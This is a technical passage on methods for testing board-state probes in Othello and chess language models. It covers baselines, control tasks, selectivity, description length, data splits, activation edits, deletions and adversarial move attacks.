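Just-flipped discs allow a more demanding test of the baselines, again alongside discs that a different legal move would have flipped. If no disc in either group had flipped before the latest move and there are no forfeits, three simple predictors do as follows:

| Predictor | Discs that flipped | Discs that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "theirs" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
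| No-flip board | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Theirs" if in line with the latest move, otherwise "mine" | 100% | 0% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

Both "always theirs" and the no-flip board score 50% when averaged across the two groups, although either could look perfect on one group alone. The in-line rule is harder to rule out, and its score depends on how the researcher chooses the discs that didn't flip.

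If every control is a legal move out of line with the disc, the in-line rule gets every disc right without checking whether the move encloses anything. A better test of whether a model applies the flipping rule uses legal moves that are in line with the disc but leave it unflipped because no disc of the mover's colour stands at the other end. With only these controls, the in-line rule also averages 50%, and a higher score requires information about the rest of the line.

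## Controls: whether the probe or the model does the work

A probe's score depends on both the activations and the probe, even when no simple rule can match that score. The activations might encode each disc's owner directly, or only information from which the probe computes the owner. When the probe gets a square wrong, the error may be in the model's own representation or only in the probe's reading of it.

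Non-linear probes trained on absolute labels are known to do some of the computation themselves, probably by using their hidden layer to work out a piece's colour from the model's signals for whether the piece belongs to the current player and which colour is to move.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

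A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on memorisation, so its small advantage may come from the probe rather than ELMo. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but didn't work reliably.

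Selectivity is still a standard check, but a highly selective Othello probe could do part of the computation itself. Two hidden units per square are enough to turn ownership into colour, and a probe that small can memorise very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore goes too far for Othello when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

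### Random labels for Othello

In Othello, the random labels have to depend on something that recurs from game to game, or the probe can't apply what it learned to the test games. The whole move list is a poor choice because it hardly ever repeats after the opening. The latest move does repeat, but it has only 60 possible values. If the activations give each move its own direction, even a linear probe with 512 inputs can store a random label for each move, and the control won't distinguish linear from non-linear probes.

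The latest two moves are a better choice, because they form 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. A control task could work like this:

1. For each pair of moves and each square, toss a coin once to choose "mine" or "theirs", and keep the results in a fixed table.
2. In every training and test position, leave the empty squares as they are and replace the owner of each disc with the table's entry for the latest two moves.
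3. Train the same kind of probe on the same games with the same settings.
4. Subtract its accuracy on discs from the real probe's accuracy on discs.

Because the control leaves empty squares unchanged, selectivity measures only ownership. Guessing gets 50% of the discs right. A linear probe that can only add separate contributions from the two moves would get about 57%, because it has 119 free parameters to fit 3,540 random binary labels. A probe with a large enough hidden layer could approach 100%. The model's middle layers may already mix the two moves, so a linear probe trained on those layers could do better than 57%. No published study of Othello or chess probes appears to include a control of this kind.

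Another control shuffles the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models, swapping labels only between states at the same position in the chain of thought. The Othello equivalent would swap whole boards between games at the same move number. A probe trained on the shuffled boards can learn only how common each label is on each square at each stage of the game, which gives about 62% accuracy.

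Neither control tests whether the probe can work out flips by itself. The best evidence on that comes from untrained networks, where Li and colleagues' non-linear probe did barely better than their linear one. A probe that could compute the board from a jumbled list of moves would have done much better. The non-linear probe might still be able to finish a calculation that a trained model has partly completed.

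### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task. In their view, probing estimates how much information the activations contain about the labels. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, so the best choice is the most accurate one, however complex.

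They also point out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task almost perfectly. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This objection is weaker in Othello, where a few rules determine every board and there are no exceptions to memorise.

The main argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that a perfect probe could score 100% even on an untrained network, as long as every move list produces different activations. A network can't add information to its input, and under that condition it doesn't lose any either, so the probe could recover the moves and replay the game. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward result and suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't offer a measure of that.

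Hewitt and colleagues, who developed conditional probing, reply with the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain text but is far less useful to a reader without the key. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes can use. The choice of family is a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. For Othello, choosing linear probes tests whether weighted sums of the activations are enough to identify each square's contents.

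*How High Is 0.6?* applies conditional probing to Othello-GPT. Adding the activations to the baseline facts changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 with absolute labels (colour) and by +0.180 with relative labels (ownership). The activations therefore add much more information that a linear probe can use about ownership than about colour.

The control score also depends on the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang had found a similar effect between layers of ELMo. From the first layer to the second, their linear probe's accuracy fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, perhaps because words are harder to identify in the second layer. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing different probes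 on the same activations.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the true label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Without a probe, each Othello square takes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and the whole board takes 101. A probe that gives every true label a probability of 0.99 reduces the total for the board to about 0.9 bits.

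The receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe is expensive to send. Voita and Titov's online code avoids sending it. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on that block. They use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total cost is

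$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i+1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs many examples pays for it in the early blocks.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, which shows that the probe needed more effort to learn them. Measuring bits still requires choosing a kind of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues note, though Voita and Titov found that their results changed little across ten probe settings.

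### Probes with more and less capacity

If a larger probe recovers many more squares, either the model holds the information in a more complicated form or the larger probe is computing it. This ambiguity is rarely a concern with relative labels, because the non-linear probe in *How High Is 0.6?* did no better than the linear one. Extra capacity also didn't make up for unsuitable labels. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, linear probes with relative labels beat non-linear probes with absolute labels at every layer, by 90.9% to 63.4% at the first and 99.5% to 98.3% at the last.

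Capacity can also go down. The tensor product probe designed by Lee and colleagues gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ of, for example, 52 numbers and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$ of 2 numbers. A map $M$, shared by all the squares, turns the activations $h$ into a table $B$ with 52 rows and 2 columns. The score for a label on a square is

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c \qquad \text{with} \qquad B = M(h)$$

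Every entry of $B$ is a weighted sum of the activations, so every score is too. An ordinary linear probe can therefore compute anything this probe can. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, the two would be equivalent.

Two numbers per label are enough because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the softmax. For the same reason, a third of an ordinary linear probe's 98,304 weights are redundant, and 65,536 would give the same predictions. The tensor product probe's 56,582 is 42% smaller than the full count but only 14% smaller than the count without redundant weights.

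Cao and colleagues trained both probes on the same positions at layer 5:

| Probe | Weights | Squares wrong | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 56,582 | 0.80% | 64 × 0.0080 = 0.51 |
| Linear | 98,304 | 0.63% | 64 × 0.0063 = 0.40 |

The tensor product probe makes about one more mistake than the linear probe every nine boards. Both probes read the same activations, so the model can't be the source of this gap. At least a fifth of the tensor product probe's mistakes must be on squares that the linear probe gets right.

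Lee and colleagues also compressed a trained linear probe to about the same size as the tensor product probe by keeping only the 80 most important combinations of its weights. Its accuracy fell to 85%. They conclude that the tensor product probe captures structure shared between squares and isn't just a smaller linear probe. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because they trained it at its final size but compressed the linear probe only after training. Training a linear probe under the same size limit from the start would be a fairer test.

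One of their baselines also helps separate probe errors from model errors. They gave each combination of square and label a random vector and created artificial activations by adding up the 64 vectors that describe a board. A tensor product probe trained on these activations got 99% of squares right. Since the activations encode the full board by construction, the remaining errors, roughly 0.6 squares per board, come from the probe. If a probe makes as many mistakes on these activations as on a real model's, its mistakes on the real model are not evidence that the model failed to represent part of the board correctly.

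### Accuracy against the number of games

A probe trained on too few games makes mistakes that more data would fix. To check for this, a researcher can train it on 1,000 games, then 2,000, 4,000 and so on, test it on the same unseen games each time, and plot the average number of wrong squares per board. If the curve is still falling at the largest training set, the remaining errors don't prove that the model lacks information about those squares.

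Published results give a rough version of this curve for linear probes with relative labels:

| Work | Data for fitting | Accuracy | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How High Is 0.6?* | about 600 games, 8 positions each | 98.6% | 0.90 |
| Cao and colleagues, layer 5 | 14,000 games | 99.37% | 0.40 |
| *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, layer 5 | 50,000 games | 99.4% | 0.38 |
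| Nanda and colleagues, layer 5 | about 100,000 samples before improvement stopped | 99.4% | 0.38 |

This comparison suggests that more than half the errors at 600 games come from the shortage of data, and that the average changes little after 14,000 games. A curve from a single experiment would be stronger evidence, because the studies used different test positions and training settings.

The shape of a curve also helps estimate where it will level off. Suppose a probe makes 0.90, 0.65 and 0.525 mistakes per board when trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 games. The second doubling removes half as many mistakes as the first. If that pattern continues, the curve will level off at 0.40, so someone who stopped at 4,000 games would wrongly attribute about 0.125 mistakes per board to the model.

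Rare situations need their own curves. Positions after forfeits make up so little of the training data that average accuracy could level off while accuracy on them is still rising. The same training runs can also be used to compute Voita and Titov's online code length, if each probe is scored on the next block of games.

If a probe's accuracy doesn't rise with more training games, that doesn't prove that the information is missing. Linear probes with colour labels, for example, stay at about 75% however many games they train on.

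### Splits, openings and seeds

Training and test positions can overlap even if each game is kept within one split, because different games can start with the same moves. If two games share their first five moves, the model's 512 activations after the fifth move are identical. There are only 1,396 possible sequences of five moves, and 14,000 training games will include nearly all of them. By move eight there are 390,216 possible sequences, so most test positions are new.

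The remedy for memorisation is to remove test positions whose move list also occurs in the training games. A stricter version removes every board that occurs there, even if the moves came in a different order. Both versions mainly remove early positions, which are easy, so the score may fall even if the probe memorised nothing. Comparing scores at the same move number avoids this problem.

Cao and colleagues describe a collection of 990,623 games, sorted alphabetically, in which the opening E6 is underrepresented, with 10.78% of the games. Even a careful split by game gives the training and test data the same imbalance, so the test score can't reveal it.

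Comparing error rates on C4, D3, E6 and F5 provides a check, because rotating the board by half a turn or reflecting it across either long diagonal maps these squares onto one another and leaves the starting position unchanged. If the collection had equal numbers of games starting with each of these moves, the four squares would have equally difficult histories, and a clear difference in their error rates would come from the model or the probe. Too few games in this collection open with E6, so a difference could also come from the games. Giving each E6 game a weight of 2.32 and every other game a weight of 0.84 restores the balance.

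Every game in the collection lasts exactly 60 moves, so it has no games that ended with squares still empty, and weights can't make up for their absence.

The loading procedure can make the problem worse, because it reads only the first 30,000 games in the file when drawing 20,000. Those 30,000 are less than 4% of the training part, and if that part is still in alphabetical order, they all start with the same move. Counting the openings in the drawn games takes a few seconds and would show whether this has happened.

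Repeating the experiment is useful only if something relevant changes. A new seed for a linear probe's starting weights should make almost no difference once training has finished, because the probe's loss has no separate local minima. Drawing new games from the whole collection tests whether the result depends on the sample. A claim about what this kind of model learns also requires training the model itself several times. Chawla and colleagues used a single fixed seed for all their models and probes, which makes their results reproducible but doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

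Small differences in accuracy can disappear when the random seed changes. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer scored higher than the second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%). In Othello, differences of that size would amount to about 0.1 wrong squares per board, as much as the gap between the linear and tensor product probes.

### Choosing the layer and other settings

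Choosing the best layer on the test games inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose eight layers are equally good and each gets 67% of boards right at a given move number. With 1,000 test games, the best of the eight would score about 2 points too high on average if their sampling errors were independent. The actual bias is smaller because all the layers are tested on the same games, but choosing the layer on separate validation games removes it.

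The same applies to every other setting. Cao and colleagues tried seven strengths of the penalty on large weights for their tensor product probe and chose one on validation data. The probe scored 99.20% with the chosen penalty and 99.11% with the strongest. That difference is more than half the gap between their two kinds of probe.

A yes-or-no probe, such as one that reports whether a disc has just flipped, needs a threshold, unlike a probe that picks the highest of three scores. The threshold should also come from the validation games. Cao and colleagues chose the threshold for their illegal-move detector on the same games they used to report its hit rates, 65.8% for illegal moves and 68.3% for legal ones. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because a clearly different threshold lowered the average of the two rates by 0.6 points.

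### Reading the remaining errors

After these checks, the researcher can run other probes on the boards that the main probe gets wrong. Useful comparisons include a probe trained on different games, a non-linear probe and probes on neighbouring layers.

| Result on a wrong square | Likely source | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on other games gets it right | the first probe | a borderline case that either probe could get wrong |
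| Only a non-linear probe gets it right | the limits of linear probes | the non-linear probe computed the answer |
| Probes get it right only at later layers | the model hadn't finished computing it | the earlier layer stores it in another form |
| Probes get it right only at earlier layers | the model no longer keeps it in that form | the later probe needs more data |
| Every probe at every layer gets it wrong | the model | wrong labels, or a form that none of the probes can read |

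When two probes are both wrong about a disc's owner, their agreement on the wrong label adds little evidence, because probes rarely mistake a disc for an empty square and so will nearly always give the same wrong answer. How often they fail on the same squares is more informative. If the linear and tensor product probes made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about the same square on only about one board in 300. Almost any real overlap will exceed that, because some squares are hard for every probe. The comparison should therefore be limited to similar squares, such as those with discs flipped by the latest move.

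Different kinds of probe can also tend to make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten non-linear probes with a hidden layer. The non-linear probes often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. The linear probes more often mistook adjectives for nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the non-linear probes combined separate clues that ELMo itself may not combine. Pimentel and colleagues conclude instead that a more accurate probe is less likely to mislead overall. For Othello errors, it is safer to use both kinds of probe and treat squares where their predictions differ as unresolved.

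Nanda and colleagues could not fully recover some boards at any layer. These boards are good candidates for model errors, but the test required all 64 squares to be correct at a single layer. A board would fail even if layer 5 missed only A1 and layer 6 missed only B2, although every square was readable at one of those layers. Checking each square across layers would distinguish such boards from those with a square that is wrong at every layer. The researcher should first correct the labels after forfeits.

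A square's state may be available to the model even if every probe gets it wrong, because the probes read only the activations at the latest move, while the model's later layers can also use those from earlier moves. Giving the probe activations from several moves would test this, but it would also give the probe more information from which to compute the board on its own, so the control tasks would have to be rerun with the larger input.

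## Testing whether the model acts on the decoded board

Even a probe that got every square right and passed every control would show only that the activations contain the board. The model might still predict moves from something else, such as rules of thumb about recent moves. The model may also predict legal moves correctly when the decoded board has a wrong disc, because different boards can allow the same moves.

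### One harmless mistake and one harmful one

Suppose that in the sample game, after C4 and C3, Black plays C2. This encloses the white disc on C3 and flips it. Black now has discs on C2, C3, C4, D5 and E4, and White has D4 and E5. The table shows White's legal moves on the true board and on two decoded boards that are each correct on 63 of the 64 squares.

| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
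| True board | B2, B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| C2 misread as white | B2, B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| C3 misread as white | B4, C1, C5, D6, E3, F4 |

C2 is the only one of the seven discs that a probe can misread in this position without changing White's legal moves. A white disc there would let White enclose C3 and C4 by playing C5, but C5 is already legal for another reason. Misreading C3, which means missing the latest flip, removes B2 from the legal moves and adds C1.

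The mistake on C2 is harmless for only one move. If White plays C5, only D5 flips on the true board, but C3 and C4 also flip on the misread board. The true board has 28 legal continuations consisting of White's move and Black's reply. The misread board allows 26 of them, plus six that are illegal on the true board.

A test based on the next move can't show whether the model uses what it stores about C2, but the model may use that information to predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, in which training shapes the activations at each move only to predict the next move. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. This suggests that ordinary models store part of the board for later predictions, although the myopic model's training was also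 less stable and it predicted moves less accurately.

### Fine-tuning models to output the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves. They took models trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the true board. During fine-tuning, they tracked how often the predicted board was exactly right and how often it allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

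They plot the two shares and describe the result in words. Even when the decoded board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. This held even for the Mamba models, which struggled to recover full boards.

This test fine-tunes the model's own weights, so the model can learn to compute the board during fine-tuning, or fail to learn it in the time available. The scores therefore can't be compared with a probe's whole-board accuracy. The result also needs a baseline, because some wrong boards would have the same legal moves as the true board by chance. A fair baseline would misread the same number of discs, chosen at random, and count how often the legal moves stay the same.

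In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its outputs on other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then scored how well the fine-tuned models told different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

| Model | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
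|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five models were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by which moves are legal and not by the board itself. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, and a model that compared whole boards would confuse similar ones too. Comparing only pairs that differ by the same number of discs would distinguish the two explanations. The positions also came from the first ten moves of the game, and all the games led to the same board by different move orders.

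Their other results suggest that the models store more than the legal moves. When they fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the training on moves. Legal moves don't directly show who has more discs, so the training on moves probably taught the model something about ownership across the board.

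### Editing the decoded board

A more direct way to test whether the model uses the decoded board is to change the board in the activations and see whether the predicted moves change with it. For each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move until their non-linear probe decoded a different colour for one chosen disc. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

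If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, they take the model's $N$ most probable moves and add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves left out. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average error of 0.12 therefore means an average of 0.06 illegal moves per position, so at most 6% of positions have any.

Nanda and colleagues used the same measure with a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for the desired label to the activations. The "before" column shows how the model's unedited predictions score against the edited board.

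| Edit | Average error before | Average error after | Positions with any wrong move, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 | 6% |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Change a disc's colour, Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 | 5% |
| The same, only after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 1% |
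| Undo the latest flip of a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 | 24% |

The unreachable boards are especially good evidence that the model acts on the decoded board. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for positions that never occur, yet its predictions fit these boards at least as well as the reachable ones.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a particular move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. For the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it also predicts which legal moves are good.

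Successful edits show that the directions found by the probe can control the model's moves, but not that an edit changed only what the researcher intended. Baldwin's edit of A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but it also turned B2 black in the decoded board. The model gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the decoded one.

This failed edit is good evidence that the model uses the board, because its moves followed the decoded board even where that differed from the intended one. It is only one example, but the check is easy to repeat. After every edit, the researcher can decode the whole board again and score the moves against both the decoded and the intended board.

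Baldwin also replaced all 512 activations at the latest move with a vector calculated from the board of a different game. This erased everything else the model had stored there. In his example, the model still clearly separated the new board's legal moves from the illegal ones. Across about 28,000 replacements, the edit worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

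### Where a readable board has no effect

The layer where a probe reads the board best can be a poor place to test whether the model uses the board. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time so that the activations after one move would represent the board after a different move. Edits in the middle layers made the model's predictions resemble those for the other move, but edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, even though the probe got 99.5% of squares right there. The model has probably already computed the moves by that point.

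A one-layer model also had a board that it didn't use. The model's top prediction was legal about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where accuracy was 90.8%. But editing the board didn't change the one-layer model's moves in the expected way. A four-layer model did respond to edits, much like the eight-layer one.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect later in the game, while those by Nanda and colleagues still worked after move 30. The two groups used different methods, and Nanda and colleagues found that edits had to cover enough layers to change the predictions.

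Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the model sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This could happen because some squares don't affect which moves are legal, so they repeated the comparison using only the squares that make each legal move possible, and the pattern remained. One possible explanation is that the model uses simpler rules late in the game, which they also suggest as a reason for the drop in probe accuracy. Another is that the model makes a rough prediction in its early layers and then uses the board to refine it.

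An edit can also work when the probe's labels describe the wrong game. Chawla and colleagues trained models on ordinary Othello and a variant. Editing along the directions for the variant's board changed the predictions for ordinary Othello about as well as editing along the directions for the ordinary board. The two boards seem to share much of their representation, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model uses exactly the probe's labels.

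### Deleting the board

Editing puts a different board into the activations, while deletion removes the board to test what the model can do without it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* deletes the board at layer 5 by setting the activations to zero along two directions per square. A retrained probe then had 33% accuracy, compared with 99.4% without the deletion.

This is evidence against a second linear copy at layer 5, but a copy could still exist in a non-linear form, in another layer or in the activations at earlier moves. The drop also doesn't show whether the model uses the board, because deleting an unused board would cause the same drop, and the researchers didn't report how the deletion affected the model's moves.

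The missing step is to delete the probe directions during normal operation, let the remaining layers run, and count the illegal moves the model predicts. Deleting two random directions per square would provide a control. If the model uses the decoded board, deleting the directions for one square should mainly affect moves that depend on the disc there.

The same study did test the moves after a different deletion, in which it switched off neurons that seem to detect a particular line of discs that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that line made it legal, compared with 0.8% of control cases, where a different line did. The neurons therefore matter for the step from board to moves, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the model must also have other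 ways of recognising that it is legal.

### Attacks on the board in chess models

The strongest evidence that models don't act on the decoded board comes from chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained. They had an attacker play White against each model in 1,000 games, each starting from ten moves of a training game. The attacker always made legal moves and won if the model's top reply was illegal. One attacker chose the moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model depends on the decoded board, making that board less accurate should lead to illegal moves.

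The attack made the probe less accurate but caused fewer failures overall than an attacker that played random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the link between the board and the moves is weak. But their totals combine illegal moves with other failures, such as predicting the end of the game too early. The table lists illegal moves separately for models trained on random games with ordinary next-token prediction.

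| Training games | All failures, attack on the board | All failures, random moves | Illegal moves, attack on the board | Illegal moves, random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.6% | 95.4% | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| 2 million | 77.9% | 85.4% | 38.5% | 29.8% |
| 10 million | 54.1% | 67.3% | 13.4% | 9.3% |

Counting only illegal moves, the attack on the board did better than random play in all three rows, even though it had less time to succeed. Against the model trained on 10 million games, its games averaged 44 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for random play. Many of the extra failures under random play may come from games that ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, where many of these models suddenly become unreliable.

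The attack is still much weaker than one that directly searches for positions where the model is likely to make an illegal move. That attack caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games against the same model. Beating random play also doesn't prove that the model uses the board, because unusual positions could confuse the probe and the model separately.

### Gradients and forced illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the board probe's loss and the move prediction loss at the last layer. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that loss fastest. If the two tasks relied on the same information, one would expect the gradients to point in similar directions.

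They were almost at right angles. The average cosine distance, which is 1 for a right angle and 0 for the same direction, was between 0.966 and 1.000 for all 24 models. So on average, a small change that damages the decoded board has little effect on the moves. But strong links in opposite directions in different positions could cancel out in the average. Averaging the absolute value of the cosine would show whether this happens.

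Their third result concerns the illegal moves that the attack on the board produced. If the model had followed a wrong decoded board, those moves should be legal on that board. The caption describes the paper's ratio as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but the main text describes it as the share that are also illegal there.

The caption's definition must be right. Some of the jointly trained probes are almost perfectly accurate, and if the decoded board matches the true board, a move that is illegal on one is illegal on the other. For those models, the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board should therefore be close to zero, and the reported ratios are low, such as 2.3% for one trained on Lichess games. The paper's conclusion, that the probe is closer to the truth than the model's moves are, also makes sense only with the caption's definition.

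For models trained on large datasets with next-token prediction, the ratio was 14.4% with random games, 18.1% with Stockfish games and 19.3% with Lichess games. So more than 80% of the forced illegal moves were illegal on both boards, and following the decoded board can't explain them. The ratio was higher for small datasets, at 38.6% for the model trained on 500,000 random games.

The model could still be using the board despite these figures. A chess model can have the right board but apply the rules wrongly, for example by moving a piece that must stay put to protect the king. Attempts to move a piece that can't move were among the most common errors in every model. The ratio also lacks a baseline for how often a plausible illegal move would by chance be legal on a slightly wrong board.

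The jointly trained models give the clearest example of a readable board that doesn't help the model make legal moves. Training the model and probe together on 10 million random games made the board almost perfectly readable, but 99.85% of the model's moves were legal, compared with 99.86% without joint training. Joint training rewards the model for making the board readable to the probe, but doesn't require the move predictor to use that board.

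### Why Othello and chess may give different answers

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Othello edits | Chess attacks and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | successful edits include the middle layers | last layer only |
| Labels | mostly relative (mine, theirs, empty) | absolute (white or black piece) |
| Training games | mostly random | random, human and engine games |
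| Test | changes the activations directly | changes the moves played, or compares gradients |

The choice of layer could explain much of the disagreement. Edits to Othello-GPT's last two layers also fail, so a study that tested only the last layer would have found little evidence that the model uses the board. A chess model might likewise use the board in its middle layers and keep only an unused copy in the last layer.

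The choice of probe labels matters because, if the model stores pieces by owner, a probe for colour may find different directions from the ones the model uses. This doesn't explain the results for the jointly trained models, whose probes read colour almost perfectly. Those models could still have one representation of the board that the probe reads and another that they use for their own predictions.

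Training data also affects how accurately a probe can read the board. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on their championship Othello model, compared with 1.7% on their random-game model. Training on human games may lead a model to rely on common patterns of play. But Balogh and Jelasity found gradients almost at right angles for random chess games too, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

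Editing the middle layers of these chess models, with relative labels, would make the comparison much fairer. Measuring gradients in Othello-GPT at both layer 5 and the last layer would also make it much fairer. If the gradients were at right angles even at layer 5, where edits are known to work, the gradient test would be a poor way to detect whether a model uses the decoded board.

### Checking the moves where the probe is wrong

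A probe's natural mistakes allow a test that needs no editing. On a board that the probe gets wrong, the model's moves may fit the true board, the decoded board or neither. The test works like this:

1. Collect unseen positions where the decoded board has at least one wrong square.
2. Use a game engine to list the legal moves on the true board and on the decoded board.
3. Set aside the positions where the two lists are the same, because they can't distinguish the boards.
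4. In the other positions, look at the contested moves, which are legal on only one of the boards.
5. Count a contested move as predicted if its probability is at least half the average for moves that are legal on both boards.

In the example with C3 misread, the contested moves are B2 and C1. A model that uses the true board should predict B2 and not C1, and a model that uses the decoded board should do the opposite.

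| The model's moves fit | Likely meaning | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The true board | the probe misread the activations | the model finds its moves without this board |
| The decoded board | the model acts on the board, including its mistakes | the same unusual position misled both |
| Neither | the model uses another representation or applies the rules wrongly | the model is uncertain about the disc |

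The test needs a control for chance. For each position the probe misreads, the researcher can find a similar one that it reads correctly, deliberately misread a disc of the same type, and count how often the model's moves fit the altered board. If the model acts on the decoded board, its moves should fit the probe's own mistakes much more often than these artificial ones.

The half-the-average rule suits models trained on random games, because these models give all legal moves about the same probability. It would fail for models trained on human games, which give bad but legal moves very low probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity faced this problem when they compared the moves legal on the true and decoded boards with the moves the model gave at least 1% probability. A model of human play can score poorly on that comparison even if it encodes which moves are legal. For such models, it is better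 to compare contested moves with legal moves that are equally rare in human games.

No published study of Othello or chess probes appears to report this test on natural mistakes, but figures from *How High Is 0.6?* suggest a possible result for Othello-GPT. The linear probe got 98.6% of squares right, so many decoded boards probably contain a mistake, yet the model's top move was illegal in only 0.06% of positions.

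Suppose, using invented figures, that half the decoded boards are wrong and that one in five of those allows one illegal move alongside nine legal ones. If the model followed the decoded board and was equally likely to rank any of the ten moves first, its top move would be illegal in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% of positions, about 17 times the measured rate. That would suggest that the probe, not the model, makes most of the harmful mistakes. The estimate is rough, partly because a move that depends on an uncertain disc is less likely to rank first, so the contested moves need to be measured directly.

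### Exact boards or matching moves

A decoded board can reasonably count as correct if it allows the right moves. Two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct prediction, so a model trained on random games doesn't need to distinguish them to predict the next move. Exact match would count the board with C2 misread as a complete failure, even though the mistake doesn't affect the next move.

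*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) extends this idea to several moves. It asks language models to write out a chess position after a list of moves, then checks how many legal continuations of the true position are also legal from the predicted one. If each further move is legal on the predicted board with probability $p$, the share of $m$-move continuations that remain legal is $p^m$. With $p$ at 98%, about 82% of ten-move continuations remain legal.

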